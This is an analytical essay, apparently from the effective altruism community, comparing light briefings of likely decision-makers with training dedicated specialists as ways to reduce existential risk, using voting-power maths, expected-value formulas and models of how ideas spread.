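# Influencing Likely Decision-Makers or Training Dedicated Specialists to Reduce Existential Risk

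## Reaching likely decision-makers or training dedicated specialists

Some philanthropists, charities and researchers try to lower the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. They spend part of their money on informing or training people. They can present a few important facts and arguments to many officials, executives and scientists, in case some of them later face a decision that could cause or prevent a catastrophe. Or they can find and train a smaller number of people who make the problem their career. Both approaches draw on the same grants and staff time, so more of one usually means less of the other. Much of the debate about the right split has taken place within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, and a good deal of it is in posts and comments on the movement's online forum.

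### Terms

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* repeats the usual definition of an *existential risk* as one that could end intelligent life from Earth early, or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but a flood that killed ten million people would not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is that people acting for the impartial good should make an outcome without existential catastrophe as probable as they can. Even someone who rejects maxipok as a guide to everything can use this standard to compare reaching decision-makers with training specialists. In that comparison, the number of officials briefed or graduates trained matters only so far as it changes the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

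Suppose a laboratory asks a government for permission to make a flu virus spread more easily between mammals, in order to study it. The health minister who must grant or refuse the request holds a *decisive role*, a position whose holder can at some moment change the outcome of a catastrophe-relevant decision. She may hold that role only on the day the request reaches her. Her deputy, who may succeed her, is a *likely decision-maker*, someone with an unusually high chance of holding a decisive role, now or later. A *key consideration* is a fact or argument that would change the decision if the decision-maker took it seriously. Here it might be that viruses have escaped from secure laboratories before. If the deputy hears this at a two-hour briefing, remembers it, and goes back to running hospitals, the briefing was a *nudge*, light influence that leaves a person aware of a consideration without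 changing their career or main commitments. (Behavioural economists use the word differently, to mean a change in how a choice is presented.) A *dedicated specialist* works mainly on reducing existential risk, as a researcher, policy expert or advocate. One example is a virologist who has left vaccine work to design checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

### One budget, spent two ways

Suppose a funder has $1 million and faces these hypothetical prices: a two-hour briefing costs $1,000 per person, and a specialist's salary and training cost $125,000 a year. The money could brief a thousand rising officials and executives, for a total of 2,000 hours of attention, or support four full-time specialists for two years, for roughly 14,000 hours of work. The specialists would spend all those hours on the problem, but they might have no contact with a minister who has to decide on a laboratory's request,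 whereas that minister might be among the people briefed.

Picking out that one person in advance is hard. In October 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, held a small strategy meeting and later published the list of participants (MIRI 2014). One was Dario Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, who now runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Anyone listing future AI decision-makers that year would have had little reason to look in a biophysics department. This is a single case chosen with hindsight, and it isn't a clear example of either of the funder's options, because MIRI introduced Amodei as a member of the effective altruism community, so he already had some engagement with these questions.

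The cost of nudging a decision-maker is also uncertain, because one briefing may not be enough. In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA, a think tank that takes AI risks to policymakers, published *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The essay estimates that the beliefs of 100 to 1,000 people determine how seriously governments take AI risk, and that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff would achieve almost nothing. The second estimate rests largely on a study of doorstep canvassing, in which ten-minute conversations shifted householders' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is only indirect evidence about chiefs of staff. The essay also discloses that its author runs the kind of outreach it recommends. But if each official needs five meetings at the same price, the funder's million reaches 200 people instead of 1,000.

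Outreach also needs people to hold those thousand meetings, and an advocate who spends every week seeking meetings with ministry officials about extinction is a dedicated specialist under the definition above. Drawing on a 2025 estimate, the CeSIA essay puts the ratio in American AI governance at about 3.6 researchers per advocate, and it favors equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. Part of the disagreement over outreach and training is therefore about which specialists to train.

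### Where the question came from

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of advanced AI "just fine" without special efforts by people worried about it. He answered "probably not". He and two interns collected what other people had said on the subject, though he warned in *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013) that the collection represented no particular group and gave no strong evidence. A reader added that it drew heavily on people from the same circle. The collection is useful for the reasons people gave, which differ more than the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" suggest.

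James Miller, an economist, thought that leaders might understand the danger and race anyway. He described a prisoners' dilemma between the United States and China. If the Americans know that China will develop AI slowly and carefully, they gain by going fast and finishing first. If they expect China to go fast, they go fast to avoid losing. China reasons the same way, so both hurry, although both would prefer that neither did. Miller thought private investors faced a similar problem. A reckless AI project looks like a better bet if its failure would end the world, because the investor's other holdings would then be worthless anyway. Robin Hanson, another economist, replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but did not explain why.

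Wei Dai, a cryptographer, imagined mainstream elites trying to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late to make a difference. Ken Taylor, a philosopher at Stanford, pointed out that nuclear technology had emerged in wartime, when it was unlikely to be used well. He expected superhuman AI to arrive in a world just as badly run.

On the hopeful side, Anna Salamon of MIRI argued that a German victory in the race to the atomic bomb would have benefited somebody, whereas nobody benefits if AI kills everyone, so all parties have reason to solve the problem together. Jonah Sinick, who had worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, noted that only two of the many thousands of nuclear weapons had ever been used, and thought that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expected that researchers and governments would see human-level AI coming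 some time in advance, perhaps years, and that ordinary economic incentives would then advance work on controlling it.

The value of a nudge depends on which of these views is right. If Sinick and Christiano are right, leaders will learn what they need to know without help, so briefing them early adds little. It also adds little if Miller is right, because leaders will know the danger and race anyway. (A specialist could still help in Miller's world, for instance by working out an agreement whose terms each rival can check.) Nudges are worth most in a world like Dai's, where leaders would act on the danger but would otherwise recognize it too late.

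Thirteen years later, the CeSIA essay reports that 40 sitting members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. That share is low for a subject with so many visible signals, which favours Dai's view. The count has doubled about every five and a half months, which favours Christiano's, though nobody knows how much of that growth is due to outreach.

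In another talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) asked whether to concentrate on specific pivotal challenges or on humanity's general capacity to cope with whatever comes. This question is easy to confuse with the choice between nudging decision-makers and training specialists, but it is separate. A funder could teach officials to reason better about small probabilities, which is broad, or tell them about one hazard, which is targeted, and could train specialists for either purpose.

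By 2020 the question had split into parts. Michael Aird, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, compiled a long list of "crucial questions for longtermists", meaning those whose answers could change the strategy of people who give great weight to the far future. He aimed to organise the questions rather than answer them. Under movement-building, he asked about the pros and cons of including people who do not work full-time on the relevant issues or who lack highly relevant skills. Under a separate heading, he asked how competent, sane and wise existing elites and experts are, and how far their actions already serve good goals. He also asked whether people would handle AI safety and governance adequately without longtermists stepping in, which is close to Muehlhauser's question.

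The argument for nudging likely decision-makers seems to have no founding text or single author. One reason may be that the effective altruism movement usually divides up its work in a way that leaves the idea out. *Cause profile*, an introductory page on building the movement's community, describes both spreading the ideas, so that more people look for high-impact work, and training those who are already dedicated. Both aim at committed people. *Bad omens in current community building*, a critical post, reports the reasoning that the movement has plenty to do and too few good people to do it, so it should produce more "highly engaged" members. The post adds that only some kinds of talent are scarce. If success means producing more of these members, an official who hears one argument and stays in her job would not count as a success.

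People have repeatedly raised this omission. *A critique of the EA community's approach to influencing non-EA actors* argues that the movement neglects outside funders, organisations and individuals, though its author wrote it in about an hour for a job-like application and is unsure how much harm the neglect does. In *Influencing pivotal individuals*, a short forum exchange, one person proposed keeping an ordinary job and using spare time to reach influential people, since someone who takes up a career in AI safety might never get to work on the central problem. One reply named a Washington think tank. Most of the other organisations mentioned advise wealthy donors, who can act in any year, unlike a minister with perhaps one afternoon to act.

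The fullest statement of the argument is an undated post in *Sophia's Shortform*, in which a forum user, Sophia, offers some rough thoughts. If humanity's survival depends on who ends up in a very small number of "pivotal rooms", she writes, it might be much easier to influence many of the likely occupants a little, so that several of them think of pausing before a dangerous step, than to fill the rooms with people whose life's work is the problem. She also asks whether the two kinds of effort are substitutes, in which case it makes sense to specialise in the better one, or complements, in which case each is worth more when there is more of the other. She finds substitution the simpler assumption but leans, without much confidence, towards complements.

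Sophia has another reason for wide contact, which does not depend on reaching people who will make pivotal decisions. Small, powerful groups sure of their own good intentions have often done harm, and outsiders who understand what specialists are saying can push back when the specialists are wrong. But courting powerful people reduces trust. *An elephant in the community building room* says that searching for the most influential people often gives an impression of secrecy and elite control, though it does not have to.

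### Three claims that people run together

A full case for nudges over specialists makes three claims, and accepting one of them does not commit anybody to the next.

It matters who holds the decisive role. The usual argument is that power over catastrophes is concentrated. *Who shapes global risk* says that very few groups can influence a nuclear war, and that one's neighbours cannot. But a group can be powerful even if the individuals in it are interchangeable. If the law, the advisers and the governing party would have led any health minister to approve the flu experiment, replacing the minister would not have changed the decision.

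Even a nudge can influence people in decision-making roles, but their response is uncertain. A reader of Muehlhauser's collection relayed a remark by Sergey Brin, the co-founder of Google, that the politicians he had met were thoughtful and well-meaning but seemed to spend 90 per cent of their effort on beating the other party. A minister like that might understand and agree with the point about laboratory leaks but act on it only if doing so did not help her opponents.

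The claim that influencing role-holders does more good than training specialists with the same money depends on both claims above and on several others. The funder must be able to reach the right people in advance, or afford to reach nearly all the candidates. The idea must stay intact and persuasive until the decision is made. The official must be someone who would not have heard it otherwise. The briefing must not do harm, for example by making a dangerous technology seem desirable. And the influence must do more good than the specialists the money would otherwise have trained. Sophia's comparison doesn't establish this last condition, because she says only that light influence might be *easier*. Getting a committed person into the room could be fifty times harder and still be a better use of the money, if that person would act where a hundred nudged officials would hesitate. The importance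 of the role is therefore as good a reason to help a specialist become the minister, or get a job close to the minister, as it is to nudge whoever holds the role.

Different evidence bears on each claim. Researchers can test whether individuals matter by studying what happens when a leader or leading scientist dies unexpectedly, since the timing of such a death has little to do with prevailing conditions. Historians can add cases in which one person's refusal or signature seems to have decided the outcome, but people remember those cases because they are striking, so they may not be typical. The best test of whether officials respond to information is a randomised experiment in which researchers brief some officials but not others and compare what the two groups do. Such experiments can follow officials for months or a few years, usually through routine decisions, whereas the choice that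 matters may come decades later and under pressure. Programmes' records show who attended and where alumni work now, but without a comparison group they can't show what those people would have done otherwise. The ideal test of whether nudging likely decision-makers works better than training specialists would spend equal sums on each and measure the change in the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can observe that probability, so the comparison has to rely on estimates, and the weaker ones affect the result as much as the stronger.

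## The argument from decisive roles as a calculation

### When one person makes a difference

Quantifying a decisive role requires first defining what makes it decisive. The political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967), in *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, distinguished whether a person's actions changed the outcome from whether someone else in the same position would have done the same thing.

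A person can change the outcome only if the situation is open to change and the person is well placed to change it. In the example of the health minister considering the flu experiment, her refusal will change little if a laboratory abroad is about to run the same experiment. If an independent regulator issues the permits, the situation is open to change, but she is not well placed to change it. If any other minister would also have refused, the outcome depends on the office rather than on who holds it.

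Greenstein's rough test for that last condition is to imagine how the other available people would have performed in the same circumstances. He adds that, strictly, the test concerns a person's characteristics rather than the person. This matters for nudges, because a nudge leaves the same minister in place and changes one thing she knows. Suppose every plausible minister would approve the experiment because none of them has heard of laboratory leaks. Replacing the minister would change nothing, but telling her about the leaks might change the decision. So the condition for a nudge is that this person would choose differently if she knew this fact.

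Two of Greenstein's footnotes support the argument from decisive roles. Drawing on work by Robert Lane and David Sears, he expects personal differences to affect behaviour more when a subject is vague and remote and people struggle to assess the consequences of acting. Most existential risks fit this description. He also points out that a skilled person can alter the situation, so anyone who treats it as fixed will underestimate the effect individuals have.

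### How often one vote decides

We can measure how well placed a person is by her pivotality, the probability that her choice changes the collective outcome. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines a voter's pivotality as the probability that a motion passes if she votes yes, minus the probability that it passes if she votes no, with everyone else's votes unchanged. If a minister alone decides whether to grant a permit, these probabilities are 1 and 0, so her pivotality is 1.

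On a board of nine that decides by majority, a member's vote matters only when the other eight split four to four. If each of the eight votes yes or no independently with equal probability, there are 2^8 = 256 equally likely combinations of votes. The split is even in 70 of them (the number of ways to choose four people from eight), so each member's chance of being decisive is 70/256, or about 27 per cent. For larger bodies, Gelman and colleagues use the approximation √(2/(πn)), where n is the number of voters. For a chamber of 435, the size of the US House of Representatives, this gives 3.8 per cent. The House is about 48 times as large as the board, and each member's chance of being decisive is about a seventh of a board member's.

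Real votes are rarely like coin flips. If each of the other eight board members is 80 per cent likely to vote yes, they split evenly less than 5 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent likely they do so about once in 200 votes. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model on American and European elections and rejected it. The chance that one vote decides an election falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters, much faster than the square-root rule predicts, because large electorates split evenly less often than the coin-flip model implies. Elections differ from legislatures, but a similar correction can be applied to the House. If nobody knows in advance how the chamber leans, and the expected yes share could be anywhere from about 40 to 60 per cent, a member's chance of being pivotal drops from 3.8 per cent to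 a little under 2 per cent. Kaniovski and Das (2014), in *Measuring Voting Power in Games with Correlated Votes Using Bahadur's Parametrisation*, simulated every possible voting game with up to six players and found that the standard measures also tend to overstate power when votes are positively correlated.

Parties change the figures more drastically. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, returned to the nine voters and supposed that five of them agree to vote for whatever most of the five prefer. Each of the five is then decisive whenever the other four in the bloc split evenly, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. The four outsiders can't affect the result. With a bloc of only three, each insider has a 39 per cent chance of being decisive and each outsider 16 per cent. If the outsiders respond by forming two blocs of their own, everyone has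 a 25 per cent chance, less than before anyone formed a bloc.

The same reasoning applies to a House in which a majority party of 220 always votes together. If its members choose the party's position by a free vote, each has a pivotality of about 5 per cent and the opposition has none. If the leadership chooses the position, the leadership has most of the pivotality. Congress is now close to that pattern. According to Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026), majorities of the two parties opposed each other in a record 85.3 per cent of recorded votes in 2025, though repeated procedural votes inflate the figure somewhat. On those votes, House Republicans stayed with their party 95 per cent of the time on average and House Democrats 93 per cent. But the Republican majority was thin, and one of its members complained that about 20 colleagues kept voting down the procedural motions that bring bills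 to the floor.

A campaign that briefs all 435 members would therefore spend most of its time on people whose votes are not in doubt. It would do better to concentrate on party leaders and on the few members who might break ranks. (Voting arithmetic also leaves out some of what a legislator can do. She can raise a neglected subject or press for a hearing without being the deciding vote on anything.)

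### Five factors and a break-even point

A funder can estimate the value of a campaign of nudges by multiplying five quantities:

Expected reduction in existential risk = N × p × c × d × V

N is the number of people the campaign reaches, and p is the chance that each of them comes to hold a decisive role. The factor c is the chance that the holder's view settles the matter, which covers both how pivotal she is and whether the situation is open to change. The factor d is how much the campaign has raised the probability that she chooses the safer option by the time she decides. V is the existential risk that the safer option removes, in percentage points.

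Others have estimated political influence in this way. Gelman and colleagues remark that one might expect election campaigns to spend their effort in proportion to the chance that a vote is decisive times the number of votes changed per unit of expense, which is c times d divided by cost. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, made a longer calculation of this kind in *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*. It considered an able, motivated Oxford graduate in philosophy, politics and economics, a degree common among British ministers. It gave her 1/300 of the influence that MPs and ministers have, gave MPs and ministers 1/16 of the influence over public spending, and multiplied by a budget of £720 billion to get £150 million. It then divided this by between 2 and 20, because unusual aims are hard to pursue in politics and much political influence is slow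 and indirect. 80,000 Hours warned that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A funder concerned with existential risk has a harder calculation to make, because V, unlike a government's budget, cannot be looked up.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the factors combine. Suppose a campaign reaches 1,000 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of holding a decisive role, so ten are expected to hold one. The holder's view settles the matter in 20 per cent of cases, which leaves two people. The campaign makes each of them 2 percentage points more likely to choose the safer option, so the expected number of changed decisions is 0.04. If each changed decision reduces existential risk by 1 percentage point, the campaign reduces it by 0.04 percentage points in expectation.

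That is roughly a 4 per cent chance of removing one point and a 96 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Even if every number were right, a funder of such a campaign would probably never see it work, and couldn't conclude from its failure that the estimate was wrong.

Suppose the campaign takes 20 hours of staff time per person, enough to find each one, prepare, and meet several times. For 1,000 people that is 20,000 hours, or ten person-years of 2,000 hours each. Dividing 0.04 points by ten gives a break-even rate of 0.004 points per person-year. If a dedicated specialist removes more risk than that in a year of work, specialists are the better use of time.

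Whether specialists reach that threshold is uncertain, though some people have tried to estimate it for AI safety research. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. The break-even point is 40 microdooms per person-year. One model in the post, which the post calls "extremely naive and simple", implies that one additional career averts 49 microdooms, or fewer than two a year if a career lasts 30 years. The model starts from a field of 350 people and assumes that returns grow with the logarithm of the field's size, so the value of one more person is inversely proportional to that size. With 2,500 people already in the field, the model gives about 7 microdooms per career.

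*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* instead divides the whole field's expected risk reduction by the number of researcher-years. Its middle estimate assumes a 50 per cent chance that 2,500 researchers, working for five years, reduce the risk by 5 points, which gives 0.0002 points, or 2 microdooms, per researcher-year. Its low estimate (a 1 per cent chance of a 1-point reduction, shared among 10,000 researchers over 20 years) is about 4,000 times smaller. Both figures are averages, and a comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a similar exercise, observes that an extra researcher should be worth less than the average one, since a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success that a field of 1,000 would have.

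All these figures are below 40 microdooms a year, most of them far below, but this only weakly supports nudges, because the figures are at least guesses at real values for specialists, whereas the 40 comes from round numbers chosen for illustration. The table below gives the break-even point, in percentage points per person-year, when p and d are each ten times lower or higher than in the example.

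| | d = 0.2% | d = 2% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1% | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| p = 1% | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| p = 10% | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Suppose a specialist removes 0.001 points a year. In the middle of the table, nudges are then four times as good as specialists. If either p or d is ten times lower, specialists are two and a half times as good as nudges, and if both are ten times lower, specialists are 25 times as good. Informed people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about either number, so we can't use the formula to settle the question until somebody measures them.

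There is some evidence on p for one role, member of Congress. In *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015), 80,000 Hours estimated that about 100,000 Americans between 40 and 75 had worked as congressional staff, and that 102 of them were then in Congress. Since the membership turns over about three times in 35 years, about 1 in 330 former staffers serves at some point. The figure for Harvard Law School graduates is similar, about 1 in 375. Among staffers who want a seat, the odds may be nearer 1 in 40, though that depends on a guess that one in eight wants one.

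The assumed p of 1 per cent lies between those two estimates for staffers, but a seat in Congress is not a decisive role in the example's sense. A randomly chosen former staffer has a 0.3 per cent chance of winning a seat and, if elected, at most about a 4 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote. If a campaign briefed 1,000 former staffers to influence one such vote, and the other numbers stayed the same, it would remove about 0.002 points of risk instead of 0.04. That is about 2 microdooms per person-year, which happens to match the middle estimate for AI safety researchers.

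### Many people or a few

The example spends 20 hours on each person. Whether this is sensible depends on how well the funder can predict who will hold the role and how quickly extra hours with one person stop helping.

Suppose that 20 hours with a person produces a lasting shift of 2 points, and that 2,000 hours, a full year of someone's work, produces a shift of 30 points. If each of 1,000 candidates has the same 1 per cent chance of a decisive role, spending 20 hours on each gives 1,000 × 1% × 2%, or 0.2 role-holders swayed. Spending 2,000 hours on each of ten candidates gives 10 × 1% × 30%, or 0.03. Spreading the time across all 1,000 is almost seven times better, because nearly all the time spent on the ten goes to people who will never hold the role.

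Now suppose the funder knows which ten people will hold the ten roles. Spreading the effort over 1,000 people still sways 0.2 of those ten, because the other 990 briefings are irrelevant. Concentrating the same budget on the ten sways three, which makes depth 15 times better.

Breadth has an advantage only if the first hours spent on each person are the most productive. If the CeSIA essay is right that one half-hour meeting achieves almost nothing, a campaign can also spread its hours across too many people to influence any of them. A sensible funder would spend each further hour wherever p × c × the gain in d from that hour is greatest. In practice, this means starting with the most likely people and working down the list, so doubling the size of a campaign will usually less than double its value.

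Uncertainty about who will matter also shrinks with time, which suggests waiting. Once ten people hold the ten roles, a campaign could spend 200 hours on each, or one person-year in total, a tenth of the time the original campaign took. If the lasting shift were still 2 points, the result would be the same 0.04 points. Early outreach therefore achieves more per hour only if 200 hours with someone in office shift her choice by less than 0.2 points, a tenth of what 20 hours achieve beforehand, or if nobody can get an appointment by then. Either is possible, since a junior official may have an afternoon for an outsider, whereas a minister may have fifteen minutes. And in some cases the role is visible only in hindsight, as with the biophysicist at MIRI's 2013 meeting.

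The most extreme form of depth is putting a committed person into the role. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* recommends that readers consider running for office, partly because they would probably do better than whoever they replaced. That is the right comparison, since d for a committed candidate is the difference between her choice and her rival's. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* disagrees, arguing that influencing officials already in office would work better. It responded to a failed run for Congress whose supporters had argued that even a chance of success below 1 per cent would be worth taking, given the enormous value of passing a White House plan for pandemic prevention.

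On the assumed numbers, the post is right. Suppose a candidate spends ten years seeking a seat, has a 1 in 40 chance of winning it, and would be 50 percentage points more likely than her rival to make the safer choice once elected. With c and V as before, she removes 0.0025 points of risk, while the campaign of nudges removes 0.04 points for the same ten person-years. But if the nudges fade so much that d is 0.2 per cent, the campaign removes only 0.004 points. A candidate with a 1 in 8 chance would then remove three times as much. Those are the best odds 80,000 Hours found among Harvard Law graduates who want a seat. The calculation leaves out any useful work she may do while seeking the seat.

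### Busy officials, fading memories and backfire

Decision-makers already have more advice than they can use, and other people also influence their choices. 80,000 Hours estimated that British MPs and ministers have only an eighth of the influence over policy. It halved their share three times, to account for voters, other players in party politics (such as financial interests), and civil servants and regulators. It then cut the share again, by up to three quarters, for any politician whose aims few others share, which may include preventing human extinction. Opponents also campaign. A laboratory that wants a permit will brief the minister in the same week as its critics, and will probably send more people.

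Defenders of nudging can answer that the minister only has to remember laboratory leaks when the application arrives, and the subject will have her attention then anyway. Fewer people lobby about extinction than about taxes, so a single clear point has less competition. Expertise is also scarce in some of these bodies. 80,000 Hours notes that in recent years fewer than 10 per cent of House members had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This reply works best for decisions that nobody with money has noticed yet. Once a company's revenue depends on the decision, d should be lower.

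The delay between the briefing and the decision may reduce the estimate more. Suppose a briefing makes an official 10 percentage points more likely to choose the safer option if she has to decide the next day, and that the effect halves every five years. After ten years 2.5 points remain, close to the 2 in the example. If the effect halves every year, a hundredth of a point remains, and the campaign is worth about 1/200 of the estimate. Reminders would help. An hour a year for ten years would raise the time spent on each person from 20 hours to 30, which is worthwhile if the surviving shift grows by more than half. Officials could also be encouraged to act while they still remember the briefing. 80,000 Hours suggests that much of a politician's influence comes through norms and precedents that successors inherit, and a rule about flu experiments that an official writes this year can stay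 in force after she has forgotten the briefing.

The worst case is a negative d. An official who hears that a technology could threaten everyone may decide that her own country must have it first. Another may associate the warning with a political faction she dislikes. Suppose that, of the role-holders whose view is decisive, 6 per cent move to the safer option because of the campaign and 4 per cent move away from it, which gives the net shift of 2 per cent used in the example. If 7 per cent move away instead, d is minus 1 per cent, and the campaign adds 0.02 points of existential risk. Fading and distraction only make a campaign useless, but when d is negative, each additional person it reaches increases the risk.

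Specialists can also do harm. A comment on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* argues that the hard part of such work is making its effect positive, since poor research distracts others and exaggerated results encourage false confidence. So the possibility of harm does not by itself favour specialists. It is a reason to test a message on a few dozen people before taking it to a thousand, and to choose considerations that have the same implications for everyone who hears them. "Viruses have escaped from secure laboratories" is safer in this respect than "whoever masters this technology first will have an enormous advantage".

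### Rivals who leave a leader little choice

Competition makes the head of a leading AI company a less clear example of a decisive role than many people think. Suppose five companies can each build a dangerous system, and the danger begins as soon as any one of them releases it. A chief executive with complete authority over her own company can refuse to release its system, but this prevents the danger only if all four rivals also hold back. If each rival independently has a 50 per cent chance of holding back, her refusal has a 1 in 16 chance of being decisive, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the figure falls to less than 0.2 per cent.

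Competition could also enter the formula elsewhere. A chief executive may accept the warning but release anyway because she expects to lose the market otherwise, which is James Miller's prisoners' dilemma and lowers d. Or her refusal to release may delay the danger by only the three months a rival needs to catch up, which lowers V. These are partly different descriptions of the same pressure, so a critic who lowers c, d and V separately to account for competition will underestimate the value of nudges.

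The objection is strongest for the decision to release a system, but the head of a company also decides how much computing power goes to safety research, who inside the company may use its most capable system, and how well to protect that system from theft. Caution can put her company at a disadvantage to its rivals, though the choice is still hers. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the people who allocate a company's computing power will also decide which safety ideas get a serious trial there. But outside researchers can pursue the ideas she rejects as long as at least one company sells access to a system near the frontier. Her influence therefore depends partly on whether companies keep selling access to their best systems or reserve them for their own use. It also depends on how far ahead her company is. When progress is fast, a three-month lead may mean having a much more capable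 system, and a company with that margin can delay somewhat without falling behind.

Influencing several leaders together can achieve more than the sum of influencing each one alone. If five companies each have a 50 per cent chance of holding back, all five do so about 3 per cent of the time. Raising one leader's chance to 70 per cent brings that to just over 4 per cent, while raising all five to 70 per cent brings it to 17 per cent, about eleven times the gain for five times the effort. But a nudge is likely to achieve far less than a 20-point shift, and with shifts of 2 points each, the extra gain from reaching all five together almost disappears. So when a handful of known companies are competing, sustained work with all of their leaders is better than light contact with any of them. An official who can bind all five companies is also more valuable to reach than any one chief executive,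 unless some of the companies are in a country where the official has no authority.

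## What a lightly informed decision-maker can and cannot do

The calculation above used a single figure for how far a campaign shifts a leader's choice, but the shift depends on the kind of decision as well as on the briefing. A health minister who remembers that viruses have escaped from secure laboratories can refuse the flu experiment, or delay it and ask for advice, without knowing much else. But if the head of an AI company hears that a new system has passed most of its safety tests and failed two, she has to judge what those failures mean, and she can't do that from a general belief that AI is dangerous. People who favour depth expect most decisions that matter for existential risk to require this kind of judgement.

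*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of CeSIA, ranks policymakers on four levels. At Level 0 they know that serious people see a big problem, and at Level 1 they are convinced of it. At Level 2 they push for safety, and at Level 3 they do so even if it requires sacrifice or leaves them isolated. A nudge can take an official to Level 0 or Level 1, which may be enough if the safer option requires little sacrifice. If choosing it would anger her party, she probably needs to be at Level 3, and the essay places roughly three members of the US Congress at that level. It also roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author has met in international forums are not yet at Level 0.

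### What survives a short briefing

One argument for depth is that ideas can lose content and nuance when people pass them on. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compared this to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. He used "fidelity" to mean how much of an idea's content and nuance survives. His main example was "earning to give", the proposal that some people should take well-paid jobs in order to donate more. The philosopher William MacAskill had set it out in a 15-page journal paper, with qualifications about who would otherwise fill the job and what each person is best suited to. After he and others gave interviews about it, one headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

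Vaughan judged a way of communicating by four components:

- breadth, or how many ideas it can cover
- depth, or how much nuance it can add to each
- environment, or whether people are in a setting where they might change their minds
- feedback, or whether the communicator can notice misunderstandings and adjust

A long private conversation does well on all four, and a heated political argument on Twitter fails on every one. A two-hour briefing for one official falls in between. She can ask questions and nobody is watching her concede a point, but there is time for only one or two ideas, which she may then have to pass on. A junior official might tell a chief of staff, who tells the minister's adviser, who tells the minister. If each retelling keeps 80 per cent of what matters (an invented figure), the minister hears about half.

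Vaughan also worried that a garbled version would put off people who would have liked the accurate one. A minister who has dismissed an exaggerated warning may not agree to a second meeting. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity Vaughan wrote for, therefore focused less on mass media and more on books, podcasts and in-person meetings.

The argument rests on examples rather than measurements, and some evidence suggests that two of its aims conflict. *Ideas Worth Spreading*, by Sepehri, Duclos and Haghighi, reports 12 field and laboratory studies in which online talks that covered more topics were less popular. Popularity is different from understanding, but a campaigner with half an hour of a busy person's time has a similar problem. The lesson is to focus on one consideration and leave out the rest, which works only if that consideration is useful by itself.

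In a later forum comment, the model's author noted that some misunderstandings do more harm than others, which the original article had not mentioned. The idea of giving to effective charities seemed safe to spread widely, because people who half understood it rarely did anything bad. This is another reason to prefer the message about laboratory leaks, which can lose most of its detail and still make a minister cautious. By contrast, a minister who half understands a warning about powerful AI may remember only that AI is powerful.

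The model also has critics who accept nearly all of it. One had spent more than six years using social media for political campaigns, advising politicians and training over 500 activists. In an unfinished draft post, this campaigner agreed that the movement should keep communicating mainly through long conversations and books, but disagreed that it should stay off social media. People there will discuss its ideas anyway, the campaigner argued, and newcomers will meet a distorted version first if nobody states them properly. *Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA* argues instead that feeds reward the most extreme summary of any idea, so taking part helps to spread the distortion. Neither post includes data on what readers came away believing.

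The critic's point applies more strongly to officials than to the public. An official who hears nothing from specialists on existential risk still hears about AI from others. The CeSIA essay cites a count of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. A simplified briefing may be much less accurate than a seminar and still leave an official better informed than the 84 industry meetings would.

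Understanding an idea accurately may also matter less than having colleagues who have heard it too. In a model by Douglas Guilbeault and the sociologist Damon Centola, described in PNAS's *Well-connected members of tight-knit groups spread controversial ideas much more readily than “influencers”* (2021), a person takes up a complex idea only after enough of her contacts have done so. Such ideas spread outwards from small supportive groups instead of passing along a chain. If officials behave like this, a funder who briefs one person in each of a thousand offices leaves each of them with an unusual idea that no colleague has heard. If the funder instead briefs ten people in each of a hundred offices, each has nine colleagues who have heard it. The second plan covers fewer offices, so the funder has to be more confident about which ones will matter.

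### Power without much commitment

The fidelity model is one of five in the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2019 overview, *Models of Community Building*. Two of the others explain why the movement's organisations have tended to favour depth. The concentric-circle model sorts people by how engaged they are with the community, and the funnel model describes how to increase their engagement. The Centre concluded at the time that it should concentrate on people who were already highly engaged, because it expected the largest gains there.

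Agarwalla and Khandelwal object that a funnel encourages organisations to measure the people who stay, who are the easiest to count, and to overlook those who leave. A nudged official who attends one event and goes back to her ministry looks the same in the funnel's records as someone who lost interest.

The fifth model is more useful for comparing her with a specialist. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *A three-factor model of community building* treats the good a person can be expected to do as a product:

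good done = resources × dedication × realisation

Resources are what the person has to offer, such as money, skill or influence. Dedication is the share of those resources she devotes to helping others, and realisation is the good done per unit devoted. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives 10 per cent to a charity that provides a year of healthy life for every $1,000 provides five years of healthy life annually.

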